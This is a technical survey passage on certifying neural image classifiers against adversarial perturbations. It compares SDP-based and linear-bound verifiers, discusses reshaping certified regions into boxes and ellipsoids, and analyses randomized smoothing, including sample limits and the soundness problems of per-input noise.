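The affine-image paper tests nine networks that Chiu and colleagues had retrained to keep the product of norms small, and five trained without this restriction. For the nine, it keeps the radii and settings of the earlier paper, which used 200 test images per network. The table gives verified accuracy in per cent, with average seconds per image in brackets. "Norm product" is the Lipschitz certificate from the spectral norms, and BICCOS is the branch-and-bound verifier with inferred cuts. The unrestricted networks are in the last three CIFAR-10 rows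 and the two MNIST rows above them.

| Network, $\ell_2$ radius | Norm product | alpha-CROWN | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with branching | Attack failed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST MLP, 1.0 | 29.0 | 1.5 (1.4) | 40.5 (58) | 32.5 (1.9) | 44.0 (2.1) | 49.5 (8.4) | 50.5 |
| MNIST ConvSmall, 0.3 | 77.5 | 0 (2.4) | 17.0 (129) | 81.5 (5.2) | 84.0 (1.8) | 84.5 (1.9) | 84.5 |
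| MNIST ConvLarge, 0.3 | 77.0 | 0 (8.2) | 0 (150) | 79.5 (33) | 82.5 (5.1) | 82.5 (7.4) | 84.0 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A, 24/255 | 39.0 | 7.5 (2.2) | 20.0 (98) | 49.0 (4.8) | 51.5 (2.9) | 54.0 (8.7) | 55.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B, 24/255 | 33.0 | 0 (3.2) | 3.0 (143) | 49.5 (9.0) | 52.5 (6.7) | 58.0 (11) | 59.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-C, 24/255 | 36.5 | 24.5 (1.9) | 35.5 (40) | 42.5 (4.8) | 45.0 (3.3) | 45.5 (7.1) | 47.0 |
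| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, 24/255 | 33.0 | 6.0 (2.3) | 18.0 (102) | 43.5 (3.9) | 47.5 (3.6) | 51.0 (8.0) | 52.5 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvDeep, 24/255 | 39.5 | 22.5 (2.5) | 31.5 (59) | 45.5 (11) | 47.5 (5.7) | 49.5 (7.1) | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, 8/255 | 47.5 | 2.5 (11) | 6.0 (140) | 63.5 (39) | 66.5 (7.7) | 70.5 (14) | 72.5 |
| MNIST CNN-small, normal, 0.15 | 0 | 3.0 (2.3) | 30.5 (112) | 42.0 (8.4) | 69.0 (10) | 86.5 (27) | 98.0 |
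| MNIST CNN-small, adversarial, 0.25 | 0 | 0 (2.5) | 3.5 (147) | 33.0 (7.8) | 90.5 (4.4) | 96.5 (7.0) | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-small, normal, 8/255 | 0 | 5.0 (2.3) | 25.0 (104) | 34.5 (7.4) | 51.5 (21) | 61.5 (40) | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 0 | 0.5 (2.5) | 13.5 (123) | 9.0 (8.0) | 39.5 (25) | 49.0 (49) | 63.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv-4, 32/255 | 0 | 0.5 (2.5) | 13.5 (116) | 14.5 (7.3) | 37.5 (21) | 42.0 (43) | 53.0 |

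The norm product takes at most 1.2 seconds. All times come from a server with four RTX 4090 graphics cards, and the branching methods had a limit of 150 seconds per image.

The simple norm product beats alpha-CROWN on all nine restricted networks and BICCOS on all but the MLP. Branching on individual neurons evidently does little to make up for bounding lines that don't account for the Euclidean ball. SDP-CROWN comes within 10 points of the upper bound set by attacks on eight of the nine networks, and the new method adds between 2 and 11.5 points.

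The five unrestricted networks show a much larger difference. Their norm products range from 325 to 1,132, compared with 0.8 to 5.1 for the others. CNN-A-Adv has a product of 632, so at a radius of 32/255 the Lipschitz certificate would need a margin of up to about 112. It verifies no images, while SDP-CROWN verifies 9% and affine-image SDP-CROWN verifies 39.5%. In separate tests of the changes on a few images, freeing $g$ tightened the margin bounds, adding the tilted ellipsoid tightened them further, and optimising the scales $l_i$ gave the best bounds.

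This matters because restricting the norms reduces accuracy. The MNIST networks ConvSmall and CNN-small have the same layers, but the restricted one classifies 87.5% of the images correctly, while the normally trained and adversarially trained ones classify 98.5% correctly. With branching, the new method verifies 96.5% of the images on the adversarially trained network at a radius of 0.25. No verifier could reach 96.5% on the restricted network at any radius, because that network classifies too few images correctly.

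Even with branching, a large gap remains on CIFAR-10 between the verified share and the upper bound from attacks: 14.5 points for CNN-A-Adv, 14 for the normally trained CNN-small, and 11 for CNN-A-Adv-4. Better attacks might close part of these gaps, but we can't tell from the table how much. On the restricted networks, the gap is at most 2 points.

The evidence on scale is also incomplete. On ConvLarge, the largest network in the table and a restricted one, the program uses the ball from the norm product because that ball is already nearly tight. It uses the tilted ellipsoid on only five networks, and only for their first layer. Each of these networks has fewer than 10,000 inputs and neurons. So far the method supports only ReLU networks.

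A full SDP may still be tighter on very small networks, but the published figures conflict. Chiu and colleagues report that a full SDP verified 53% of the images on the MNIST MLP, in 0.3 hours per image. In the affine-image paper, an attack failed on only 50.5% at the same radius. If the network and the images are the same, both results can't be right, because a sound method can't verify an image that an attack has broken. An SDP solver that stops at an approximate solution could produce such an error unless the program turns its output into a rigorous bound.

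## Changing the shape of the certified region

All the methods so far tighten the bound on the margin but keep the certified region a ball. However tight the bound, the ball can't extend past the nearest adversarial example, and its radius is the same in every direction. If a small change to one pixel alters the prediction while another pixel hardly matters, the first pixel limits how far both can change. A box or an ellipsoid with a separate width for each input dimension can cover far more safe inputs, even with the same bounds.

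### A separate width for each input

For example, the margin $m(x) = 1 + 4x_1 + x_2$ has a minimum of $1 - 4\epsilon_1 - \epsilon_2$ over the box $|x_1| \le \epsilon_1$, $|x_2| \le \epsilon_2$ around the origin. The box is safe as long as this minimum is positive. The table shows three boxes at the limit, where the minimum is zero.

| Choice of box | $\epsilon_1$ | $\epsilon_2$ | Sum of half-widths | Area |
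|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal half-widths (a ball) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Largest area | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| Largest sum of half-widths | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The second box has 56% more area than the ball, but its smaller half-width is only 0.125. Maximising the sum of the half-widths puts the whole margin into the less sensitive input, which reduces the region to a line segment.

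For a network, the task is

$$\max_{\epsilon}\; \sum_{i=1}^n \log \epsilon_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_j(\epsilon) \ge \delta \ \text{ for every rival } j,$$

where $g_j(\epsilon)$ is a proved lower bound on the margin over the box and $\delta$ is a small positive number. The volume is $2^n$ times the product of the half-widths, so maximising the sum of logarithms maximises the volume. The logarithm also keeps every half-width above zero.

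If the margin is linear, $m_0 + a\cdot x$, the best half-widths are $\epsilon_i = m_0/(n|a_i|)$, so each input uses an equal share of the margin. The geometric mean of these half-widths is the ball's radius times the ratio of the arithmetic mean of the $|a_i|$ to their geometric mean. In the example this ratio is $2.5/2 = 1.25$, and the area grows by its square. Reshaping therefore helps most when the inputs' sensitivities differ greatly, and doesn't help when they are equal.

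### Optimising the widths on a network

Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, solve this problem with linear bounds. They use parallel bounding lines, as in Fast-Lin, and keep the interval-arithmetic bound wherever it is tighter. The resulting bound is differentiable with respect to every half-width, so gradients show which pixels' half-widths can grow without reducing the margin much.

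Their solver, the augmented Lagrangian method, moves the constraints into the objective. It repeatedly minimises $-\sum\log\epsilon_i$ plus a penalty for violated constraints, then adjusts a multiplier for each rival class according to how far its constraint is from holding. The result may still violate a constraint slightly. The program therefore multiplies all the half-widths by 0.99 until the bounds prove the box safe, and this last step makes the certificate sound. (Like FROWN's printed test, the constraint bounds the two scores separately, which is looser.)

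The next table gives average results for networks with three hidden layers. Pixel values range from $-1$ to 1, and the box column gives the geometric mean of the half-widths. SVHN contains colour photographs of house numbers.

| Data and layer width | Training | Ball | Box | Ratio |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, 300 | Normal | 0.0309 | 0.0350 | 1.13 |
| MNIST, 300 | Adversarial | 0.0507 | 0.1404 | 2.77 |
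| Fashion-MNIST, 1,024 | Normal | 0.0134 | 0.0141 | 1.05 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1,024 | Adversarial | 0.0208 | 0.0306 | 1.47 |
| SVHN, 1,024 | Normal | 0.0022 | 0.0072 | 3.27 |
| SVHN, 1,024 | Adversarial | 0.0054 | 0.0281 | 5.20 |

The boxes gain much more on adversarially trained networks. Liu and colleagues think that these networks are insensitive to many pixels, so the boxes can widen along those pixels without using up much of the margin. On one MNIST image, some half-widths reached about 0.4, although the training attacks had changed each pixel by at most 0.1.

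The boxes for different images also had nearly the same shape. For the adversarially trained 300-neuron network, the half-widths of the boxes for two test images had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, compared with about 0.75 for random vectors with entries between 0 and 1. A program could therefore use the shape found for one image as the starting point for the next.

### Recovering a region from a failed certificate

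The certified region can sometimes be reshaped without a new optimisation. When a program fails to certify a ball, it has still computed linear lower bounds $m_j(x) \ge a_j\cdot x + b_j$ that hold throughout the ball. The prediction can't change in the part of the ball where all these bounds are positive, so the certified region is the ball with a piece cut off for each rival class whose bound becomes negative.

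Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk (2019), in *Training Provably Robust Models by Polyhedral Envelope Regularization*, use this fact to extract a smaller certified ball. If every linear function is positive at $x_0$, the radius

$$r = \min\left(\epsilon,\; \min_j \frac{a_j\cdot x_0 + b_j}{\|a_j\|_q}\right)$$

is certified. Each fraction is the distance from $x_0$ to the hyperplane where one bound reaches zero. The limit $\epsilon$ is necessary because the linear bounds may be false outside the original ball.

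The small network by Marzari and colleagues, with its output treated as a margin, shows how much a failed test can contain. Its centre is $(0,1)$, and CROWN's area rule certifies $\ell_\infty$ radii up to about 0.340. At radius 0.4, the rule gives

$$f(x) \ge -5.618\,x_1 + 7.891\,x_2 - 5.295.$$

This function is 2.60 at the centre but falls to $-2.81$ in one corner, so the test fails. Dividing 2.60 by the sum of the absolute coefficients, 13.51, gives a certified radius of 0.192.

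The function is positive on all but a triangle in one corner of the square. The square's area is 0.64 and the triangle's is 0.089, which leaves a certified area of 0.551. The minimum adversarial distortion is 0.3415, so no safe square around this centre can have an area above 0.467. The failed test at radius 0.4 therefore certifies a larger area than any successful test of a square around this centre could.

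The smaller ball is mainly useful in a search for the radius. An ordinary binary search learns from the failure only that it should try values below 0.4. With the recovered ball, it can look between 0.192 and 0.4. This speeds up the search but doesn't enlarge the best radius, because the recovered radius equals the tested one only when the ordinary test succeeds as well. (The paper states that the distance to the hyperplanes always falls as $\epsilon$ grows. This isn't true of CROWN's rule, whose slopes can switch. In the earlier one-input example where radius 2.8 failed and 3 succeeded, the distance is 2.39 at radius 2.8, and at 3 the bound is a positive constant that never reaches zero.)

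The recovered ball matters more if a program can run only one test per image. On CIFAR-10 networks tested once at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 2/255, Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk recovered a non-zero radius for 10% to 20% of the images, all of which Fast-Lin had left uncertified. On one network trained for certification, this raised the average certified radius from 0.0024 to 0.0032. On normally trained networks, both averages were zero to four decimal places, presumably because the linear bound was negative even at the centre of most balls.

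The program can also use the limited range of pixel values. It finds the nearest point on the hyperplane, moves any pixel outside the range back to its limit, and recomputes the others. This usually takes at most five rounds and can only increase the distance.

### Shrinking a box with updated bounds

The linear bounds from a failed test can also produce a certified box. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method of this kind, PARADE, to find large regions in which the network gives every input the same wrong answer. Certifying a region for the correct answer uses the same calculation, with the correct class in place of the wrong one.

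PARADE starts with a box around examples that an attack has found and computes a linear lower bound over it. If the bound is negative somewhere, PARADE shrinks the box until the bound is at least $-p$, where $p$ is a chosen fraction of the current violation, and then computes a new bound. It repeats this until the bound is positive everywhere in the box. Shrinking the box until the first bound was positive everywhere would also complete the proof, but it would remove too much of the box, because a bound computed over a smaller box is tighter.

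For pixel changes, each shrinking step maximises the sum of the widths. The lowest value of a linear function over a box is linear in the box's limits, so the step is a linear program. Dimitrov and colleagues accept that a few pixels may end up with zero width, because most others then keep a wide range. For rotations and other transformations with only three or four parameters, they found it more effective to maximise the logarithm of the volume, which encourages similar widths.

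On a CIFAR-10 network with about 62,000 neurons, the median PARADE region contained about $10^{573}$ images, compared with $10^{380}$ for a method that shrinks every side by the same amount. Spread over 3,072 inputs, this difference corresponds to only about 16% more values per input.

Dimitrov and colleagues also adapted the method of Liu, Tomioka and Cevher to this task. On an MNIST network, with the same starting boxes and about 200 seconds for each method, PARADE found 84 regions with a median size of $10^{184}$, and the adapted method found 76 with a median of $10^{46}$. The ratio between the medians is equivalent to a factor of about 1.5 per pixel. The objective can't explain this gap, because the adapted method maximises volume and still found smaller regions. The gap is probably due to PARADE's bounds or its gradual shrinking.

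### Boxes from an exact verifier

Loose bounds limit how large a box can be certified, just as they do for a ball. *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2023) therefore replaces linear bounds with a mixed-integer verifier in a system called MaRVeL. The verifier can't supply a gradient with respect to the widths, but it returns the inputs in the box with the lowest margin. MaRVeL computes the network's gradient at those inputs and uses it to decide which sides to move outwards. If a box contains an adversarial example, MaRVeL goes back to the last safe box and freezes the sides whose movement brought the example into the box, while the other sides keep moving.

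With an exact verifier, small steps and a careful choice of which sides to freeze, this produces a box that can't be extended on any side, though a different box could still be larger. On a two-dimensional test problem, where grid search could find the optimum, MaRVeL's average width was 93% of the optimum, while methods based on CROWN reached at most 26%.

On fully connected networks for real data, MaRVeL's boxes were on average 5.1 times as wide as those from the CROWN-based methods, but took 19.9 times as long to compute. Much of this gain in width comes from the verifier. On an MNIST network with 100 hidden neurons, the widest ball certified with CROWN had a diameter of 0.024, and reshaping it gave an average width of 0.027, about an eighth more. With the mixed-integer verifier, whose bounds are tighter, reshaping nearly tripled the width, from 0.073 to 0.196. MaRVeL took 42 minutes per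 image on this network, compared with about half a minute for the best CROWN-based method. Average width is also the quantity MaRVeL maximises, so the comparison favours it over a method designed to maximise volume.

### Ellipsoids from uneven noise

Randomized smoothing, the subject of the next section, certifies a classifier that takes a majority vote under random noise. If the noise is Gaussian with the same standard deviation in every direction, the certified region is an $\ell_2$ ball. With a separate standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each input, it becomes the ellipsoid

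$$\sum_i \left(\frac{\delta_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2 \le r^2,$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation and $r$ depends on how clearly the winning class leads. The reason is that dividing each input by its $\sigma_i$ turns the noise back into the ordinary kind. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, apply the same rescaling to many other noise distributions and norms.

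The largest ball inside the ellipsoid has radius $r\min_i\sigma_i$. *ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) measures volume by the proxy radius, $r\,(\prod_i\sigma_i)^{1/n}$, which replaces the smallest $\sigma_i$ with the geometric mean. For each image, ANCER chooses the $\sigma_i$ that maximise the proxy radius while keeping the best ball found with even noise inside the ellipsoid. The table gives averages over test images, with misclassified images counted as zero. For $\ell_1$, the method uses uniform noise and certifies a stretched version of the $\ell_1$ ball.

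| Data and norm | Ball, fixed noise | Ball, even noise chosen per image | Ball inside ANCER's region | ANCER's proxy radius |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 0.722 | 1.117 | 1.449 | 1.772 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_2$ | 1.098 | 1.234 | 1.810 | 1.981 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_1$ | 0.775 | 0.946 | 0.980 | 1.104 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_1$ | 0.683 | 0.729 | 0.730 | 1.513 |

In the $\ell_2$ rows even the inner ball grows considerably. Uneven noise can enlarge it by producing a different smoothed classifier, whose votes can be clearer, whereas stretching a fixed ball couldn't. In the last row, the proxy radius doubles while the inner ball hardly changes. The extra optimisation takes little time. Certifying an ImageNet image took 147 seconds with ANCER and 110 with fixed noise.

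Choosing the noise separately for each image can make the certificate unsound. The certificate for $x$ applies to the classifier that uses the noise chosen for $x$, but the program would choose different noise for the altered image $x+\delta$, which gives a different classifier. Eiras and colleagues address this by storing certified regions in memory and checking each new input against them, which slows predictions as the memory fills. Hong and colleagues instead fix the noise chosen for the clean image in their proof. This proves a property of that fixed classifier, but a deployed system may receive only the altered image and can't recover the clean image's noise from it. Using the same noise pattern for all images avoids the problem.

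### Comparing regions of different shapes

If an attacker can change each input by up to a fixed amount, certifying points beyond that range doesn't help. Suppose the limit is 0.15 in the linear example. The square with half-width 0.2 proves that every such attack fails. The larger rectangle doesn't prove this, because its half-width is only 0.125 in one direction, although the network is the same and the attacks still fail.

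For a fixed network, the simplest remedy is to keep both certificates, since the union of two safe regions is safe. Here the union has an area of 0.31. One could also require the new region to contain the old ball, as ANCER does. For a symmetric box in the linear example, this rules out any improvement, because half-widths of 0.2 already reduce the margin to zero. An asymmetric box can still improve on the ball because the margin increases with $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the upper limits can go as high as the inputs allow while the lower limits stay at $-0.2$. MaRVeL's boxes can be asymmetric.

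Eiras and colleagues call one certificate superior to another if its region strictly contains the other's. This is the safest comparison, but in most pairs of shapes, neither contains the other. Volume can rank every pair, but volumes in high dimensions are hard to interpret. Making a box 1% wider in all 784 pixels of an MNIST image multiplies its volume by about 2,400. The geometric mean and the proxy radius remove this exaggeration by measuring the $n$th root of the volume.

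A larger volume can still hide a serious weakness. If a certified region becomes 1% wider along 783 pixels and a thousand times narrower along the last, its volume rises by a factor of 2.4. A comparison of regions should therefore include both the $n$th root of the volume and the size of the largest ball inside each region, measured in the norm that limits the attacker. If the attacker has different limits for different input coordinates, the defender can rescale the coordinates by those limits and search for a radius as usual, without optimising the shape.

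The volume of a certified region may also include inputs that never occur. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) notes that a ball around the numerical representation of a sentence may contain no other valid sentence, so enlarging the ball may not necessarily protect any more text.

Volume is easier to interpret as a share of a fixed region that describes a real disturbance. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) measures it this way for a sunbeam on a stop sign. The region contains every image between the original and a version with a white triangle on it, and the program, PREMAP2, tries to prove at least 90% of that region safe. If stopped early, it still gives a valid but smaller safe set. A 90% share is informative if the sunbeam's brightness varies roughly at random, but an attacker who can choose the brightness of each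 pixel needs only one unsafe image in the remaining 10%.

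## Using random sampling instead: randomized smoothing and sampled bounds

Randomized smoothing runs the network on many noisy copies of an input and uses only the answers to certify a region around that input. It doesn't follow perturbations through the layers, so the architecture and activation functions don't matter. Another group of methods keeps the linear bounds but estimates the hidden intervals from samples.

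### Certifying a vote

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the method its standard form. Let $f$ be the trained network, and let $g$ be the classifier that returns the class $f$ chooses most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to every input coordinate. The program certifies $g$ at $x_0$ as follows.

1. Run $f$ on about 100 noisy copies of $x_0$ and note the most common class.
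2. Run $f$ on $n$ fresh noisy copies and count the votes for that class. Reusing the first copies would bias the count upwards.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound $p$ on the probability that $f$ returns this class under the noise. The bound may exceed the true probability with a chance of at most $\alpha$, usually 0.001.
4. If $p$ exceeds $\tfrac12$, return the class and the $\ell_2$ radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Otherwise abstain.

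Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, the certified radius is $0.5\times2.33=1.16$.

The formula describes the worst case, because the guarantee must hold for every base classifier that gives the winning class a share $p$ of the votes. Moving the input by $\delta$ moves every noisy copy by $\delta$ too. Cohen and colleagues prove that this lowers the winning class's share most when a flat boundary, perpendicular to $\delta$, separates that class from the rest. The winning share is then $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

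This certificate guarantees the robustness of $g$, not of $f$. Suppose $f$ is right everywhere except where the first coordinate has increased by between 0.01 and 0.02. Then the minimum adversarial distortion of $f$ is 0.01. With $\sigma=0.5$, only 0.8% of the noisy copies fall in that range, so $g$ has a certified radius of about 1.2. Both numbers are correct, but anyone who relies on the larger one has to deploy the vote, $g$, rather than $f$.

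The vote is often less accurate than the network. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues measured an accuracy of 67% for $g$ at $\sigma=0.25$, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0. They also had to train $f$ on noisy images, since ordinary training doesn't include any. A later variant, denoised smoothing, uses a separate network to remove the noise, then passes the image to the unchanged classifier.

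### The number of samples

The confidence bound limits the certified radius even if every vote agrees. After $n$ unanimous votes, the best lower bound on the winning probability is $\alpha^{1/n}$, so the radius is at most $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/n})$. The table gives the certified radius in multiples of $\sigma$ at 99.9% confidence ($\alpha = 0.001$).

| Noisy copies | All votes agree | One vote in 100 differs |
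|---|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 2.46 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 3.20 | 2.21 |
| 100,000 | 3.81 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35 | 2.31 |

More samples help most where the vote is nearly unanimous. In the last column, no number of samples could raise the radius above 2.33. The cap set by the number of samples also explains why verified accuracy at a fixed noise level suddenly drops to zero at some radius. For example, with $\sigma=0.25$ and 100,000 samples, no radius above 0.95 is possible.

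Raising the confidence takes much less computation than raising the radius. Cutting $\alpha$ from one in a thousand to one in a million only lowers the cap for 100,000 samples from 3.81 to 3.64. Confidence matters because each certificate carries its own risk of error. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, point out that probabilistic certifiers can approve inputs that are not robust. At $\alpha=0.001$, up to 50 of 50,000 certificates could be wrong on average. The randomness comes entirely from the program's own noise, though, so an attacker can't raise the chance of a false certificate above $\alpha$ by choosing a particular perturbation.

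Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with 100,000 samples on a 2018 graphics card. At that rate, certifying all 50,000 validation images would take about 1,530 hours, consistent with the more than 1,500 GPU-hours reported in *RRISE* (2026). Researchers therefore usually test smoothing on 1% of that set, as Mangal and colleagues note.

Predictions need votes too, but far fewer. With 100 noisy copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the program abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can exploit abstention by moving an image almost to the edge of its certified ball. The prediction of $g$ is still the same there, but the vote is close to even, so a program with few samples will often abstain.

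### Dividing by the square root of the dimension

The corners of an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\epsilon$ in $d$ dimensions are at an $\ell_2$ distance of $\epsilon\sqrt d$ from its centre, so a smoothed classifier with a certified $\ell_2$ radius of $R$ has a certified $\ell_\infty$ radius of $R/\sqrt d$. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, $\sqrt d$ is about 388, so an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 becomes an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.0013, about a third of one brightness step in an 8-bit image.

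For Gaussian noise, dividing the $\ell_2$ radius by $\sqrt d$ is the best possible conversion to an $\ell_\infty$ radius if the certificate uses only the voting probabilities. Cohen and colleagues prove that the $\ell_2$ ball is the largest region that can be certified from those probabilities alone. For every perturbation outside the ball, some base classifier with the same probabilities would change $g$'s prediction. An $\ell_\infty$ ball with a larger radius would have corners outside the $\ell_2$ ball, so it couldn't be certified.

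Higher resolution offsets some of the loss. Averaging each 2-by-2 block of pixels halves independent noise, so an image with twice the resolution in each direction can tolerate twice the noise. Cohen and colleagues show that the certified $\ell_2$ radius doubles too. But $\sqrt d$ also doubles, so the $\ell_\infty$ radius stays the same even in this favourable case.

### Choosing the noise for each input

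The noise level is the main quantity to optimise, and the best value differs between inputs. Suppose one input lies at distance 2 from a flat decision boundary, and another lies in the middle of a band of half-width 1 with other classes on both sides. With 100,000 samples, 99.9% confidence and votes split in their expected proportions, the certified radii are as follows.

| $\sigma$ | Flat boundary at distance 2 | Band of half-width 1 |
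|---|---:|---:|
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 1.83 | 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 1.97 | 0.46 |

The sampling cap limits the first radius at low noise, and too many copies of the second input fall outside the band at high noise.

Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, find $\sigma$ by gradient ascent on the radius. They write each noise vector as $\sigma$ times a standard normal vector, so that the gradient with respect to $\sigma$ passes through the network. The final confidence bound needs fresh samples, for the same reason as in step 2. They report that, without retraining any network, this gives 5.4% higher verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.8% higher on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 than the best fixed-noise classifiers.

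As with ANCER, choosing the noise separately for each image can make the certificate unsound, because the formula requires the same $\sigma$ throughout the ball. Alfarra and colleagues use the same remedy, a memory of certified regions, so a prediction can depend on earlier inputs.

*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) shows that $\sigma$ can hardly vary inside a certified ball. For a CIFAR-10 image with a winning probability of 0.999, no certificate can cover a second point whose noise level is below 95.3% of the level at the image. For ImageNet the limit is 99.4%. The limits are this tight because high-dimensional noise vectors all have nearly the same length. On CIFAR-10 that length is about $55.4\sigma$, with a standard deviation of only $0.7\sigma$, so a 5% fall in $\sigma$ reduces the typical length by about four standard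 deviations. A worst-case base classifier could distinguish the two noise levels by length alone and return a different class for each.

Large changes in $\sigma$ are harmless if they happen outside the ball. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) prove in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that if $\sigma$ is constant within distance $R_\sigma$ of $x_0$, and the usual formula gives a radius $R_c$, then the smaller of $R_\sigma$ and $R_c$ is a valid certified radius. They attribute the freedom to vary $\sigma$ to a proof based on Lipschitz continuity, but the result depends mostly on $\sigma$ being constant near $x_0$. The noise is then equal at $x_0$ and at the perturbed point, so the original argument with the flat boundary applies again.

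To guarantee that $\sigma$ stays constant, they treat the choice of noise as a classification problem and smooth that classifier too. One network votes on which $\sigma$ to use, which gives $R_\sigma$, and then the image classifier votes under the chosen noise. Each vote gets half of the permitted failure probability, which lowers the cap only slightly, from $3.20\sigma$ to $3.17\sigma$ with 10,000 samples. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds on average, compared with 14.1 seconds for ordinary smoothing.

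The table shows verified accuracy (%) on ImageNet, using denoised smoothing and 10,000 samples. Multiscale is an earlier method that tries several noise levels in turn. Both adaptive methods include fine-tuning, but the fixed noise levels don't.

| Noise | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed, $\sigma=0.5$ | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| Fixed, $\sigma=1.0$ | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
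| Multiscale | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The paper's main gains, such as 17.1% at radius 1.0, are relative to Multiscale. A fixed noise level of 0.5 beats dual smoothing at every radius up to 1.5. Per-input noise is useful if one classifier has to do reasonably well at both small and large radii, but a well-chosen fixed level still looks better for a single radius known in advance.

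Better base classifiers have brought larger gains. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues reached 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 and 37% at 1.0. The first row of the table shows 64.4% and 52.4% at the same radii, achieved with a 552-million-parameter denoiser followed by a 305-million-parameter classifier. The noise level can also be set separately for each pixel, as an earlier section described.

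### Getting more from each vote

The usual formula also discards some information. It assumes that a single rival receives all the votes the winner doesn't. As *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) explains, this is a simplification of

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $p_A$ is a lower bound for the winner and $p_B$ an upper bound for every rival. If the winner has 60% and no rival has more than 10%, the full formula gives $0.77\sigma$ and the simplified one $0.25\sigma$. Cohen and colleagues used the simplified version because, in their experience, the lost votes mostly go to one rival.

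Knowing more about the base classifier could help further. They give an example with $\sigma=1$ in which the base classifier returns B if $|x|<0.61$ and A otherwise. At $x=0$, class A gets 54% of the votes, so the formula certifies a radius of 0.1. But moving in either direction only reduces B's share of the votes, so $g$ returns A everywhere. A program given the location of the B region could certify any radius. Certifying a neighbouring point can't provide a similar gain, because the exact radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ changes by at most the distance moved, so the neighbour's ball never contains a larger ball around the original input. Sun and colleagues list several later procedures that change the certification step itself.

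Two papers from 2026 replace most of the sampling with prediction. *RRISE* trains a network to predict the vote shares, then calibrates those predictions once so that the resulting radii are valid with high probability. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) uses a rule that takes little compute, such as approving an input if the network's top score exceeds a threshold. It sets the threshold on unlabelled examples so that, on average over future inputs, the rule approves at most 5% whose prediction an attacker has changed.

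On ImageNet at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing certified 70.1% of inputs with 2,000 forward passes each. The faster rule approved 56.1% with 51 passes each, 50 of them for the vote on the class. Running the full certificate on the rejected inputs raised the total to 72.4%, with 829 passes on average. However, this guarantee is much weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over inputs, not for any particular image or class. It therefore doesn't protect against an attacker who can choose which image to alter.

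### Comparison with deterministic certificates

Published results for the two approaches rarely come from the same network, because each works best on networks trained for it. The next table compares results on the same data, but the times come from different hardware.

| Data, $\ell_2$ radius | Certificate and network | Verified accuracy (%) | Computation per image |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, 0.094 | Affine-image SDP-CROWN with branching, CNN-B | 58.0 | 11 s |
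| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | Smoothing, 110-layer network | 61 | 15 s |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | Smoothing, transformer with denoiser | 57.0 | 14 s |
| ImageNet, 0.14 | Deterministic method from 2023 | 35.0 | 1 pass |
| ImageNet, 0.14 | Smoothing, ResNet | 56.1 | 2,000 passes |

For $\ell_2$ perturbations, smoothing does clearly better. On CIFAR-10 it verifies about the same share of images at five times the radius, in similar time per certificate. Much of this advantage comes from network size, since the transformer has 87 million parameters and no linear-bound method in the earlier sections handles anything comparable. Size does not explain all of it, because Cohen and colleagues also smoothed a small residual network with the same architecture as one that another group had trained for deterministic certification, and smoothing did better at all but the smallest radii. They attribute this to the other group's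 training method, which pushes many weights to zero.

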